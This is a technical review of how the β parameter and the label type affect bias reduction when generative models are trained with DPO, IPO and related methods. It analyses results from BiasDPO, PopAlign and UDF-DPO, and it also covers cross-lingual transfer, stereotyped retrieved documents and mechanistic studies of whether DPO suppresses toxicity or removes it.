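| 0.1 | 0.000004 | 0.0004% | 1.13 | 53.1% |

In the original table, 80% of men and 20% of women have high incomes. With consistent scores, lowering β always brings these two rates closer and never reverses the association, as one would want from a tuning parameter. The model cannot reach perfect independence at any positive β, because the reward disappears as the model approaches independence while the penalty does not.

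A strong original bias can complicate this. Suppose that 90% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, with equal numbers of each gender. Under reverse KL, the closest table in which gender and income are independent has either 75% men, with 75% of everyone earning a high income, or 75% women, with 75% of everyone earning a low one. Its divergence from the original is 0.498, compared with 0.511 for the table with 0.25 in every cell. A very small β could therefore remove the link between gender and income partly by changing the proportions of men and women in the data.

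### Why complete training in each round can overshoot

The consistent ratio is where the process should settle, but rescoring won't necessarily take the model there. Suppose the model trains all the way to the optimum in each round before the program rescores the rows. If the current ratio is $R_t$, the next one satisfies

$$\ln R_{t+1} = \ln 4 - \frac{\ln R_t}{\beta}$$

On the log scale, each round multiplies the ratio's distance from the consistent value by 1/β and moves the ratio to the other side of that value. When β is 10, the ratio goes from 4 to 3.48 and settles almost immediately at 3.53. When β is 1, it alternates between 4 and 1 forever. When β is 0.5, it goes from 4 to 1/4, then to 64, then to 1/1024, so the share of men with high incomes would be 80%, 20%, 98.5% and 0.1% in successive rounds.

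With a small β, the model overshoots because it changes by a very large amount in response to scores that stop being correct as soon as it begins to change.

Shorter rounds solve the problem, because the process settles as long as each round covers less than 2β/(1+β) of the distance to its optimum, again on the log scale. This limit is 67% at a β of 0.5 and 18% at a β of 0.1. Li and colleagues run only several training steps before collecting new rows, which may be short enough, but the calculation doesn't show what fraction of the distance those steps cover.

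If the latest model replaces the reference model in every round, each complete round multiplies the log of the ratio by 1 − 1/β. At a β of 10, ten complete rounds would reduce the ratio from 4 to 1.62, and further rounds would bring it as close to 1 as desired. Any β above 0.5 eventually leads to independence, so within that range β determines how quickly the bias falls rather than how much remains. Below 0.5, complete rounds still overshoot by more each time.

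### Labels that discard the size of the gap

All these calculations assume that the model is trained on the actual rewards, or on win rates that reflect them. UDF-DPO instead records only which row in a pair scored higher, so a pair with a score gap of 1 gets the same label as a pair with a gap of 5.

Such "hard" labels correspond to a win rate of 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that DPO's optimum then gives the losing output zero probability at every β, because the reward gap is infinite and dividing it by β leaves it infinite.

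*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* tests DPO on three possible outputs, with one comparison of each pair. The first output beat the other two, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved almost all the probability to the first output at every penalty strength tested. IPO, the alternative loss proposed in the paper, left some probability on the other two when the penalty was strong.

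Nearly certain preferences cause a milder form of the same problem. DPO in effect rewards the log-odds of winning, so raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. In another of their examples, one of four outputs never lost a majority vote to any other, but DPO favoured an output that lost to two of the others and beat the third 99% of the time.

RLHF with a separate reward model is less prone to this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that developers usually regularise the reward model, so it underfits the preference labels and its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty can then still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

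Models that are optimal under DPO can also differ in important ways. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, when a dataset compares each pair only once, any model that gives every losing output zero probability and every winning output more than zero is optimal. Such a model can give nearly all its probability to outputs that never appeared in training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that pushing the rejected output's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, regardless of the preferred output's probability.

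Training on a fixed set of hard labels would leave only high-income women and low-income men in the income table. These two combinations have equal scores, so the program never pairs them with each other, and nothing determines how probability is split between them. A table made up almost entirely of high-income women would have nearly the lowest possible loss. The KL penalty in the original objective would prevent this, but DPO's loss includes the penalty only through the comparisons in the data.

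### Restoring the size of the gap

The simplest fix is to make the labels uncertain. When comparing a rare row with a common one in the income table, a program could choose the winner at random, giving the rare row an 80% chance, or it could give the loss a "soft" label of 0.8. DPO's optimum would then match the earlier calculations, because the labels would again reflect the size of the gap.

*C2-DPO* (2025) gives the finite target that soft labels create. If the preferred output should win with probability 1 − ε, the optimal ratio between the two outputs is

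$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

In its example, ε is 1/11, β is 1 and the reference model gives the two outputs probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, so the target ratio is 20. This ratio alone doesn't determine the two probabilities. They could be 0.2 and 0.01, or 0.002 and 0.0001, with the rest of the probability going to other outputs.

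Using the same ε for every pair would make the optimum finite, but it would still treat small and large gaps alike. With ε at 0.1, the odds of every preferred row would rise by a factor of 9 when β is 1 and by a factor of about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1.

### What β does when the labels are hard

With hard labels, β mostly changes the path that training takes. Let Δ be the amount by which training has increased the log of the ratio between the preferred and rejected outputs. The force with which the loss pushes Δ upwards is

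$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

At the start of training, Δ is zero and the gradient weight is β/2. The weight falls as Δ grows, and falls sooner when β is large. The σ term drops from 0.5 to 0.1 when Δ reaches 2.2 at a β of 1, but not until Δ reaches 22 at a β of 0.1. A smaller β therefore gives a smaller initial weight that declines much more slowly as Δ grows. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so the smaller initial weight often matters less than the slower decline.

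β can therefore still affect the result if training stops early. If training stops when the loss reaches 0.1, Δ will be about 2.25 with a β of 1 and 22.5 with a β of 0.1. The larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, as intended, but only because training stopped early.

The loss doesn't show when training should stop. Suppose a developer trains on pairs in which a picture of a female doctor is always preferred to one of a male doctor. The shares of male and female doctors become equal when Δ is 2.75, where the loss is 0.565 if β is 0.1 and 0.062 if β is 1. Beyond that point, the loss continues to fall as women become the majority. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that early stopping in RLHF can reduce the bias inherited from the reference model but can't remove it, because the optimum itself is biased.

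UDF-DPO limits training in a different way, because its labels reverse in the next round if training overshoots. The final bias then depends on β, the score threshold, the learning rate and the number of steps in each round. The smooth relationship in the table of consistent ratios therefore no longer predicts what the algorithm will do, even if the program calculates every PMI exactly.

### The limit that IPO sets

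IPO trains Δ towards 1/(2β), so β sets the size of the change directly, even with hard labels. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the target from 5 to 50, which would multiply the relative odds of the preferred output by about 5 × 10²¹ instead of 148.

Whether a target of 50 restrains the model depends on the length of the output. For a one-word answer, reaching the target would practically eliminate the rejected word. For two 100-word texts, the model could reach it with an average shift of half a log unit per word, or a factor of 1.65. Allam's best result in *BiasDPO* used IPO with β at 0.01, which therefore allowed a very large change in each answer as a whole but not necessarily in any one word.

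IPO doesn't recover the size of the reward gap either, because it gives every pair the same target. If women win every pair, a β of 0.1 would raise the share of women among doctors from 6% to about 90%. Reaching equal shares would need a β of about 0.18 for doctors and 1.23 for an occupation that starts at 40% women, so a single β would still overcorrect some prompts or undercorrect others.

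## What happened when researchers varied β

Three projects on social bias, BiasDPO, PopAlign and UDF-DPO, tried several values of β. Lowering β is often said to remove more bias but reduce quality. The results from BiasDPO and PopAlign mostly fit this claim, while UDF-DPO's fit it on some tasks and contradict it on others. The claim is plausible because a lower β lets a model move further from the reference model, but the result should also depend on the rewards and on how training runs.

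### BiasDPO and PopAlign

Allam tried several values of β with each of the four losses. Models trained with lower values generally scored better on BBQ, and the best was the IPO model with β at 0.01. This supports the idea that a lower β removes more bias. The results don't show how β affects quality, because Allam ran the other benchmarks only on that model. It scored slightly higher than the original on TruthfulQA, but TruthfulQA doesn't measure how well a model writes.

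Li, Singh and Grover trained PopAlign with β at 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 and measured bias and image quality at each value. Higher values generally gave better pictures but left a larger gap between the actual and ideal shares of each group. They used 5,000, the most conservative of the three settings, for their main experiments. They suggest that users who care more about fairness could choose a lower value.

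### Why 0.01 and 5,000 are on different scales

PopAlign's β was 500,000 times Allam's best value, but the two values aren't comparable measures of how much each model was restrained. In a language model, β multiplies a change in the log-probability of a whole text, which can easily be several units. In PopAlign, it multiplies a tiny change in how accurately the model predicts the noise in a picture.

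Suppose training lowers the average squared error on a picture from 0.1000 to 0.0996. Multiplying this difference by a β of 5,000 gives 2, which raises σ from 0.50 to 0.88. With a β of 0.1, the product is only 0.00004, and σ stays at almost exactly 0.50.

The effect of a given β also depends on whether the program averages the error or sums it. At its usual resolution, SDXL works on a compressed picture made of 65,536 numbers, so a β of 5,000 applied to the average error over those numbers has the same effect as a β of 0.076 applied to the total. PopAlign's β also incorporates the number of denoising steps and the size of the sets.

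The scale of β also varies within BiasDPO, depending on the loss. β multiplies log-ratios in DPO and KTO but sets the target gap in IPO. In SLiC, it weights a separate term that keeps a reference text likely. Lowering β constrains the model less in all four losses, but the same value doesn't constrain it equally in each.

### PopAlign's normalisation test

PopAlign has another setting that affects the balance between bias and quality. Its loss compares each picture's log-ratio with a central value, μ, which is a mixture of two averages:

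$$\mu = \alpha\,\bar{w} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{l}$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average log-ratio for pictures from winning sets, and $\bar{l}$ is the average for pictures from losing sets. Li, Singh and Grover normally set α to 0.5 but also tried 0.25 and 0.75.

| α | Gender discrepancy | Race discrepancy | HPS (quality) | CLIP (match to prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | diverged | diverged | −0.5 | 16.3 |
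| 0.5 | 0.184 | 0.258 | 25.9 | 28.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.170 | 0.222 | 23.7 | 26.4 |

Training broke the model when α was 0.25, because losing pictures then had more influence than winning ones. A picture has more influence on training when its log-ratio is close to μ. Suppose the average log-ratios, scaled by β, are 1 for winning pictures and −1 for losing ones. With α at 0.5, a typical picture of either kind has a weight of 0.27. With α at 0.25, μ is closer to the losing pictures' average, so their weight rises to 0.38 and the winning pictures' weight falls to 0.18. Training then mostly pushes the model away from the losing pictures, and a model can always get worse at predicting them.

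Setting α to 0.75 gives the winning pictures more influence. Discrepancy fell slightly and quality fell too, much as if β had been lower. Two developers using PopAlign with the same β but different values of α could therefore get different balances between bias and quality.

### UDF-DPO at three values of β

Li and colleagues tested UDF-DPO and UDF-MIX with β at 0.1, 1 and 10. The table shows the tasks they disclosed to the competing methods: predicting income on Adult, first-period grades on Student Performance and approval on Credit. Accuracy is in per cent and the parity gap is in percentage points, with standard deviations after ±.

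| Dataset | β | UDF-DPO accuracy | UDF-DPO MI | UDF-DPO parity gap | UDF-MIX accuracy | UDF-MIX MI | UDF-MIX parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1 | 76.44 ± 0.21 | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 1.39 ± 0.28 | 82.08 ± 0.23 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 5.99 ± 1.22 |
| Adult | 1 | 81.71 ± 0.38 | 1.20 ± 0.03 | 9.02 ± 1.96 | 81.96 ± 0.41 | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 5.54 ± 1.08 |
| Adult | 10 | 82.01 ± 0.30 | 1.45 ± 0.07 | 9.21 ± 1.03 | 81.94 ± 0.47 | 0.29 ± 0.09 | 7.48 ± 2.53 |
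| Student | 0.1 | 82.70 ± 3.16 | 2.39 ± 0.27 | 6.51 ± 0.92 | 78.31 ± 2.19 | 1.12 ± 0.18 | 5.26 ± 0.28 |
| Student | 1 | 78.82 ± 1.57 | 1.27 ± 0.39 | 5.07 ± 1.71 | 79.38 ± 2.46 | 1.53 ± 0.23 | 6.19 ± 1.02 |
| Student | 10 | 78.36 ± 1.97 | 1.39 ± 0.56 | 5.28 ± 1.29 | 79.52 ± 2.18 | 1.62 ± 0.42 | 5.97 ± 1.16 |
| Credit | 0.1 | 70.44 ± 1.29 | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 5.47 ± 2.38 | 88.82 ± 0.80 | 1.12 ± 0.05 | 17.69 ± 1.41 |
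| Credit | 1 | 80.05 ± 1.77 | 0.20 ± 0.06 | 17.06 ± 3.32 | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable |
| Credit | 10 | 73.19 ± 0.85 | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 10.29 ± 2.33 | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable |

UDF-DPO's results on Adult fit the claim. As β fell from 10 to 0.1, MI fell from 1.45 to 0.30 and accuracy fell from 82.01% to 76.44%. Almost all of the change came between β = 1 and β = 0.1. The loss of accuracy is more serious than it looks, because a classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would score about 76%.

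On the student data, the lowest β gave the most bias and the highest accuracy. The difference in accuracy is about the size of the standard deviations, so it may be noise, but the difference in MI is less likely to be. On Credit, the middle value of β gave the highest accuracy and the largest parity gap.

Bias and accuracy still rose and fell together. On each of the three datasets, the most accurate version of UDF-DPO was also the most biased, both by MI and by the parity gap. But β doesn't reliably predict where a model will fall on this trade-off between bias and quality.

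The second set of tasks fits the claim better. For education on Adult, employment on Credit and second-period grades on the student data, both the parity gap and AUROC rose with each increase in β. Income on Adult also fits, so the claim holds by these two measures for four of the six tasks. However, the tasks aren't independent, because each pair comes from the same generated data. The differences for second-period grades are also small.

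UDF-MIX behaved more predictably. Its MI rose with β on all five tasks with usable results. This may be because one network covers every value of β, so neighbouring values should give similar results. UDF-DPO needs a separate training run for each value, so one unusual run can disrupt the pattern.

With UDF-MIX, however, lower MI didn't always mean a smaller parity gap, and it had little effect on accuracy. On Adult's income task, accuracy was about 82% at every β. The equalised odds gap was wider at a β of 0.1 (11.84 points) than at a β of 10 (7.56 points), though the standard deviation at the lower value was 4.94. Whether a lower β looks fairer can therefore depend on the measure.

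### Errors in the published tables

The preprint by Li and colleagues and the EMNLP version contain the same errors, which affect the β results. The UDF-MIX results for approval on Credit repeat the income figures for Adult at β values of both 1 and 10, including the standard deviations of all five measures.

It is also unclear which method produced the other Credit results. A separate table of improvements over competing methods puts UDF-DPO's accuracy 2.91 points above DECAF-DP's, but the main table lists that accuracy, 88.82%, under UDF-MIX. The separate table puts UDF-MIX 15.47 points below DECAF-DP, but the main table lists that accuracy, 70.44%, under UDF-DPO, so one of the tables must have the two labels swapped. The copied rows came from UDF-MIX's results on Adult, which is weak evidence that the main table is right.

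### Filling in missing values

Li and colleagues also used the generators to fill in missing data. They hid each value in the table with a probability of 40%, let the model fill the gaps, and repeated this with five random seeds. These are the results for Adult, with accuracy on the missing categories and root-mean-square error (RMSE) on the missing numbers:

| Method | β | MI | Accuracy | RMSE |
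|---|---|---|---|---|
| GReaT | – | 18.56 ± 0.40 | 60.08 ± 0.42 | 15.12 ± 0.08 |
| UDF-DPO | 0.1 | 15.44 ± 0.61 | 56.45 ± 0.28 | 16.67 ± 0.13 |
| UDF-DPO | 1 | 15.31 ± 1.01 | 62.63 ± 0.60 | 16.41 ± 0.07 |
| UDF-DPO | 10 | 15.30 ± 0.70 | 61.50 ± 0.32 | 16.94 ± 0.22 |
| UDF-MIX | 0.1 | 15.38 ± 0.70 | 47.44 ± 0.22 | 39.87 ± 41.29 |
| UDF-MIX | 1 | 14.89 ± 0.64 | 47.28 ± 0.65 | 15.91 ± 0.09 |
| UDF-MIX | 10 | 15.33 ± 0.58 | 47.68 ± 0.16 | 16.08 ± 0.13 |

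Both methods reduced MI by about a sixth or slightly more, but changing β barely affected it. With UDF-DPO, a hundredfold change in β shifted MI by 0.14, well within the standard deviations. Reducing β to 0.1 still lowered accuracy by about five or six points, without reducing bias.

The model can change only hidden values. For any two columns, such as gender and income, neither value is hidden in 36% of rows, and those rows keep their original bias. This limits how far the mutual information between the columns can fall, but doesn't explain why a β of 10 came as close to the limit as a β of 0.1.

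The UDF-MIX result at a β of 0.1 has a standard deviation larger than its average error, so one of the five runs probably had a much higher error than the others.

These figures also need caution because the table for Credit is nearly identical. Of the 21 average results for GReaT and the two UDF methods, 20 match to two decimal places, and the other is an MI of 15.29 instead of 15.33. Two unrelated datasets would not produce such similar results, so at least one table is wrong.

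### Why the effect of β was so uneven

Li and colleagues' stated objective predicts how much of a small parity gap training should remove at each β. The earlier formula for consistently rescored rows applies to such a gap, so the best model keeps a fraction β/(1+β) of it. Training should therefore remove 91% of the gap at a β of 0.1, 50% at a β of 1 and 9% at a β of 10. UDF-DPO removed 57%, 37% and 28% relative to GReaT, averaged over all six tasks. Without the doubtful Credit results, the averages are 49%, 31% and 16%. Lowering β reduced bias on average, but by much less than the objective predicts.

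The "hard" labels are one likely reason, because they make the result depend heavily on when training stops. Li and colleagues trained for five epochs and call this the typical point of convergence, but they don't show how bias changed over those epochs at each β.

Ferrara and colleagues measured how far training can fall short of its target. They started with a model that had been trained with DPO to sign 96% of its answers with women's names and 99% with names common among black Americans, and they tried to return both shares to 50%. They made pairs of answers that differed only in the name and used each pair in both orders, so each name was preferred equally often. They also added a fixed number, $b$, to the expression inside σ. The loss is then lowest when the log-odds of the names have shifted by a chosen amount of magnitude $b/\beta$.

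With β at 0.1, the log-odds had to move by 3.39 for gender and 5.06 for race. After 1,000 steps of 32 pairs, they had moved by 2.24 and 3.68, and the shares were still 74% and 75%. The calculated target was correct, but training had moved the log-odds only about two-thirds of the required amount for gender and slightly more for race. When Ferrara and colleagues tried larger values of $b$, the model moved further by a predictable amount, so they could correct the shortfall by aiming past the target.

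Unlike this experiment, DPO with hard labels has no finite target, so other researchers' β sweeps probably also compared unfinished runs. PopAlign trained for 750 steps with a batch size of eight, or about 6,000 examples, although its neutral prompts alone had produced 30,000 pictures before filtering.

Unfinished training could also explain the student results. At a β of 0.1, UDF-DPO's accuracy and MI were both closer to GReaT's than at higher values of β, as if training had changed the model less. Overshooting, which UDF-DPO's repeated rescoring can cause when β is small, seems less likely. MI measures the strength of a link but not its direction, so an MI of 2.39 could mean that the link between grades and the protected attributes had reversed. But a reversed link would probably have made the classifier less accurate on real students, and accuracy was higher.

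The learning rate also affects how far a model moves in a given number of steps. Allam used a rate of 10⁻⁶ and PopAlign used half that, but neither paper reports varying it together with β. The UDF-DPO paper doesn't give a rate.

The standard deviations may understate the noise. Li and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the generator for each repeat or only the classifier. If they retrained only the classifier, they tested each β with only one generator, and the standard deviations don't include variation between generator training runs. The Credit results look like this kind of noise. When β rose from 1 to 10, the parity gap for approval fell from 17.06 to 10.29, while the gap for employment rose from 9.40 to 14.78, even though the same generator produced the data for both tasks.

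### Sweeps on other kinds of bias

Researchers have also varied β when using DPO to remove unwanted behaviour other than bias. *Antislop* (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to avoid 1,000 overused words and phrases, with β at 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At a β of 1, DPO reduced writing quality by less than 1% but suppressed only 74.7% of the phrases. At lower values, quality fell markedly. This matches the common claim, but changing the loss worked better than changing β. FTPO, which *Antislop* proposes, suppressed 94.4% of the phrases and also reduced quality by less than 1%.

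*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) varied β in SamPO, a version of DPO designed to stop models from favouring long answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, the standard score peaked at a β of 0.3. The length-corrected score and performance on TruthfulQA both fell steadily as β rose, even though a higher β keeps the model closer to its reference, which should preserve quality.

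### Changing β during training

Some methods adjust β automatically. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, describe and test one called β-DPO, which sets a new value for each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\bar{M}$ is the average difference in estimated reward between the preferred and rejected answers in the batch, $M_0$ is a moving average of that difference, $\beta_0$ is the starting value, and α controls the size of the adjustment. If $\beta_0$ is 0.1 and α is 0.5, β rises to 0.15 when a batch's average difference is 1 above $M_0$ and falls to 0.05 when it is 1 below. The method also filters out unusual pairs.

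Le and colleagues compared β-DPO with ordinary DPO on three small language models and two datasets of human preferences. With a larger model as judge, β-DPO had a higher win rate in five of the six comparisons, but its average advantage over all six was only half a percentage point. It was also worse at ranking preference pairs held out of training in five of the six. The ranking scores are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so most of the ranking differences could be noise.

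Neither dataset tested social bias, and there is little reason to expect β-DPO to balance groups. It adjusts β according to how clearly one answer beats another, and doesn't account for how many doctors the model depicts as women. It also uses one β for the whole batch, although doctors and nurses need different corrections. A method for balancing groups would need to track each group's current share of the model's output.

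### Choosing β in practice

A developer can't safely copy β from another paper, even for the same loss. Ferrara and colleagues found this with R-DPO, a version of DPO that penalises length. The original paper's penalty strength cut their model's answers to 138 tokens, compared with 289 for the reference model. The model also used more Markdown formatting, so one bias had replaced another. They had to use a quarter of the published strength.

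Another way to choose β is to run a sweep. For DPO on text, values from 0.01 to 1 are a reasonable start, with each about three times the last. Each value needs several complete training runs with different seeds. Copies of the model saved during training can show whether bias is still changing when training ends, and an early copy from a low-β run may be better than the final copy from a high-β run. If the chosen β is at the edge of the range, the range was too narrow.

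The next step is to plot bias against quality for every saved model, the original model and any simpler methods. The plot can show that changing the method would help more than changing β. On Adult, UDF-MIX with β at 0.1 had a smaller parity gap than UDF-DPO with β at 1 or 10, and was slightly more accurate. A developer who could accept a parity gap of 6 points would have no reason to use either of those UDF-DPO models, unless they cared more about equalised odds, where UDF-MIX's gap was about twice as large.

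The bias measure should show the direction of bias, so that a model that has overshot doesn't look the same as one that has barely changed. Settings that affect generation should also stay fixed between tests. Li, Singh and Grover found that making SDXL follow its prompts more strictly increased its discrepancy but had little effect on PopAlign's, so changing this setting would distort the comparison. Developers should choose β on one set of prompts and report results on another, since picking the best of many runs makes that run look better than it is.

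Finally, developers should measure how far the model actually moved. For a language model, this takes $n$ answers from the trained model and their log-probabilities under both models:

$$\widehat{D}_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

Dividing the divergence from the reference model by the average length in tokens makes it easier to compare across tasks. Ferrara and colleagues report this figure for each method, with three seeds and a 95% interval. In their smaller model, it was 0.038 nats per token for DPO and 0.026 for BA-DPO, which also removed most of the unwanted shift in names.

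The measured KL divergence also shows whether a model has changed more than it needed to. Raising the share of women among doctors from 6% to 50%, and changing nothing else, requires only 0.74 nats per output. If a language model has moved by 10 nats per answer and still describes nearly all doctors as men, lowering β would probably add to the unrelated changes, so the developer should check the preference pairs first.

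## Whether the reduction in bias carries over to new settings

A model that gives less biased answers on its developers' test questions may still be biased when a user writes in another language or supplies a prejudiced document. Two earlier results give reason for caution. UDF-DPO's training had covered its supposedly undisclosed tasks, and BiasGRPO made Llama 3.2 slightly worse on BBQ.

### Stereotyped documents

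Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Zhang and colleagues (not the GenderAlign team) tested whether DPO still helps when those documents contain stereotypes. They collected 22,041 sentences about gender from existing datasets and separated the stereotypes ("women don't know how to drive") from the reversed versions ("men don't know how to drive"). For each BBQ question, a program found the ten most similar stereotyped sentences and gave them to the model with the question.

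For ambiguous questions, the bias score is the percentage of answers that fit the stereotype minus the percentage that reverse it. For questions whose context gives the answer, the score is the model's accuracy when the right answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when the right answer contradicts it. The ideal score is zero in both cases.

Stereotyped documents raised the scores of all 16 models in the study on ambiguous questions, including the reasoning model o4-mini, whose score rose from 2.1 to 9.7. The documents had much less effect when the context gave the answer. Race, age and religion showed the same pattern on average.

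The researchers then used DPO to train three of the models on GenderAlign. GenderAlign's pairs are open-ended dialogues, so BBQ's multiple-choice questions were a new setting for these models.

| Model | Ambiguous, no documents | Ambiguous, stereotyped documents | Answer given, no documents | Answer given, stereotyped documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.02 | 24.01 | −3.67 | 0.50 |
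| Qwen2.5-7B after DPO | 6.25 | 21.68 | −3.47 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.65 | 14.68 | 1.69 | −0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B after DPO | 3.42 | 10.06 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.38 | 4.61 | −2.38 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after DPO | −1.78 | 3.32 | −5.06 | −0.99 |

On ambiguous questions, DPO brought every score closer to zero, with or without documents. But the documents raised bias more than the training lowered it. Qwen2.5-7B with stereotyped documents was more than twice as biased after DPO as it was without them before DPO. The training also didn't make this model more resistant to the documents, which added 15.4 points after DPO and 14.0 before. The other two models did become more resistant.

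When the context gave the answer, four of the six scores moved closer to zero and two moved further away. Zhang and colleagues expected smaller gains here, because a model that relies on the context has less bias to remove. Qwen2.5-14B's score went from −2.38 to −5.06, which may be an overcorrection, though the comparison has no error bars.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO is more robust than prompting when a model retrieves documents, but their figures for the two models tested both ways don't clearly support this. Putting four worked examples in the prompt lowered the score on ambiguous questions to 21.78 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.43 for Qwen2.5-14B, about as low as DPO did. However, the examples made the smaller model worse on questions with a given answer, where its score rose from 0.50 to 6.85. Having GPT-3.5 summarise the documents in neutral language lowered the smaller model's ambiguous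 score to 18.30, a better result than DPO achieved.

### Other languages

GenderAlign and BiasDPO are both in English. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) trained models in English and tested them in 19 other languages, though no single benchmark covered them all. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and two Aya models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

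| Training data | Method | Effect outside English |
|---|---|---|
| Panda: 95,000 sentences written to counter bias | SFT | Less bias in nearly all cases |
| BiasDPO: preferred replies only | SFT | No effective reduction in bias |
| BiasDPO: 1,100 pairs | DPO | Less bias on every benchmark for the Aya models |
| Jigsaw: 95,000 non-toxic comments | SFT | More toxicity |
| DetoxDPO: preferred replies only | SFT | More toxicity |
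| DetoxDPO: 25,000 pairs | DPO | Less toxicity in every model |

SFT reduced bias more than DPO, but it used about 86 times as many examples. When both methods used BiasDPO, DPO reduced bias more. The training curves suggest that a larger version of BiasDPO could have had a stronger effect. Only DPO reduced toxicity, which suggests that a model needs training examples of the toxic text it should avoid.

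Reducing bias and toxicity often weakened the models' other abilities. Llama 3.1 answered one toxic German prompt with text that was non-toxic but not in German. SFT on Panda sharply reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions and made the models more likely to reply in the wrong language. DPO on BiasDPO made the Aya models' output less fluent but more varied. After training on DetoxDPO, the Aya models kept to the language of the prompt as often as before, so switching languages does not explain their drop in toxicity.

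The reduction in toxicity was generally larger in languages with more text on the web. The correlation was moderate, between 0.4 and 0.6 in size, except in the Aya models. Similarity to English in grammar or language family did not predict the size of the reduction. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend training in the language that people will use, especially if it has little text on the web.

The reduction also depended on the kind of bias. In Llama 3.1, bias generally fell most for the subjects the training data covered, although it also fell for others, particularly in languages other than English. These measurements are rough. One benchmark, StereoSet, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to one that reverses the stereotype, with 50% as the ideal. The four models started between 52% and 57%, so they had little room to improve, and the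 benchmarks often identified different models as the most biased.

### Removed or only suppressed?

Neplenbroek and colleagues noticed that the models' least toxic replies to toxic prompts often treated the prompt as a quotation or a headline. After DPO, one model continued a string of insults by attributing them to a Canadian family. A model can reply like this without losing any of its ability to write insults.

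Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for that ability inside GPT-2 medium. Much of a language model's processing takes place in layers of artificial neurons. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's internal state at some point in a text, such a layer adds

$$\sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = f(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed vector that makes certain words more likely. The activation $m_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ contributes, and depends on how well the current state matches another fixed vector, $\mathbf{k}_i$. Some of the $\mathbf{v}_i$ mainly promote swear words and insults. Training could remove toxicity by changing those vectors, or suppress it by keeping their activations low.

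Lee and colleagues trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. No part of the network changed much, including the vectors that promote toxic text, but many small changes shifted the internal state so that it activated those vectors less. The researchers could make the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors, so DPO had suppressed the ability without removing it.

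Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that this explanation was incomplete. They copied the activations of selected neurons from a DPO-trained model into the original and measured how much of the drop in toxicity this reproduced. The 256 neurons most closely linked to toxicity reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2 medium, but only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. Roughly half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the rest moved towards it, leaving a net reduction.

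Yang and colleagues also got a similar result without training, by adjusting activations directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, one setting of this method lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.183, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. But the method was slightly worse than DPO at continuing Wikipedia sentences.

Both studies tested DPO itself, but on toxic language rather than stereotypes. A stereotype is an association between ideas, so a network may store it differently from a swear word. However, Arif and colleagues' result for Vicuna-13B looks like suppression, because gendered words almost disappeared from the model's text while the imbalance between male and female words barely changed.

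Research on implicit bias tests for associations that remain when a model no longer states a prejudice openly. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with Meta's aligned version. The researchers asked explicit questions, such as whether the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". They also set implicit tasks, in which the model had to pair "black" and "white" with such words. An unbiased model would reject the explicit statements and pair the words at random, scoring 50% on the implicit tasks.

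| Test | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the biased statement | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: matches "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The aligned model looked much better on one test and much worse on the other. The experiment can't show whether DPO was responsible, because the two versions differ in everything Meta did after the initial training.

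Sun and colleagues think the aligned model processes "black" and "white" as colours, so its training against racial bias isn't triggered. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, its implicit score fell to 38.5%. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they found that the aligned version represented the two words more as colours than as races, while the base version represented both meanings about equally.

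They also tested this explanation by making the smaller aligned model more aware of race. Fine-tuning its early layers on examples that treat the two words as racial terms lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 42.3% and explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. Methods that try to make a model ignore race could therefore increase bias.

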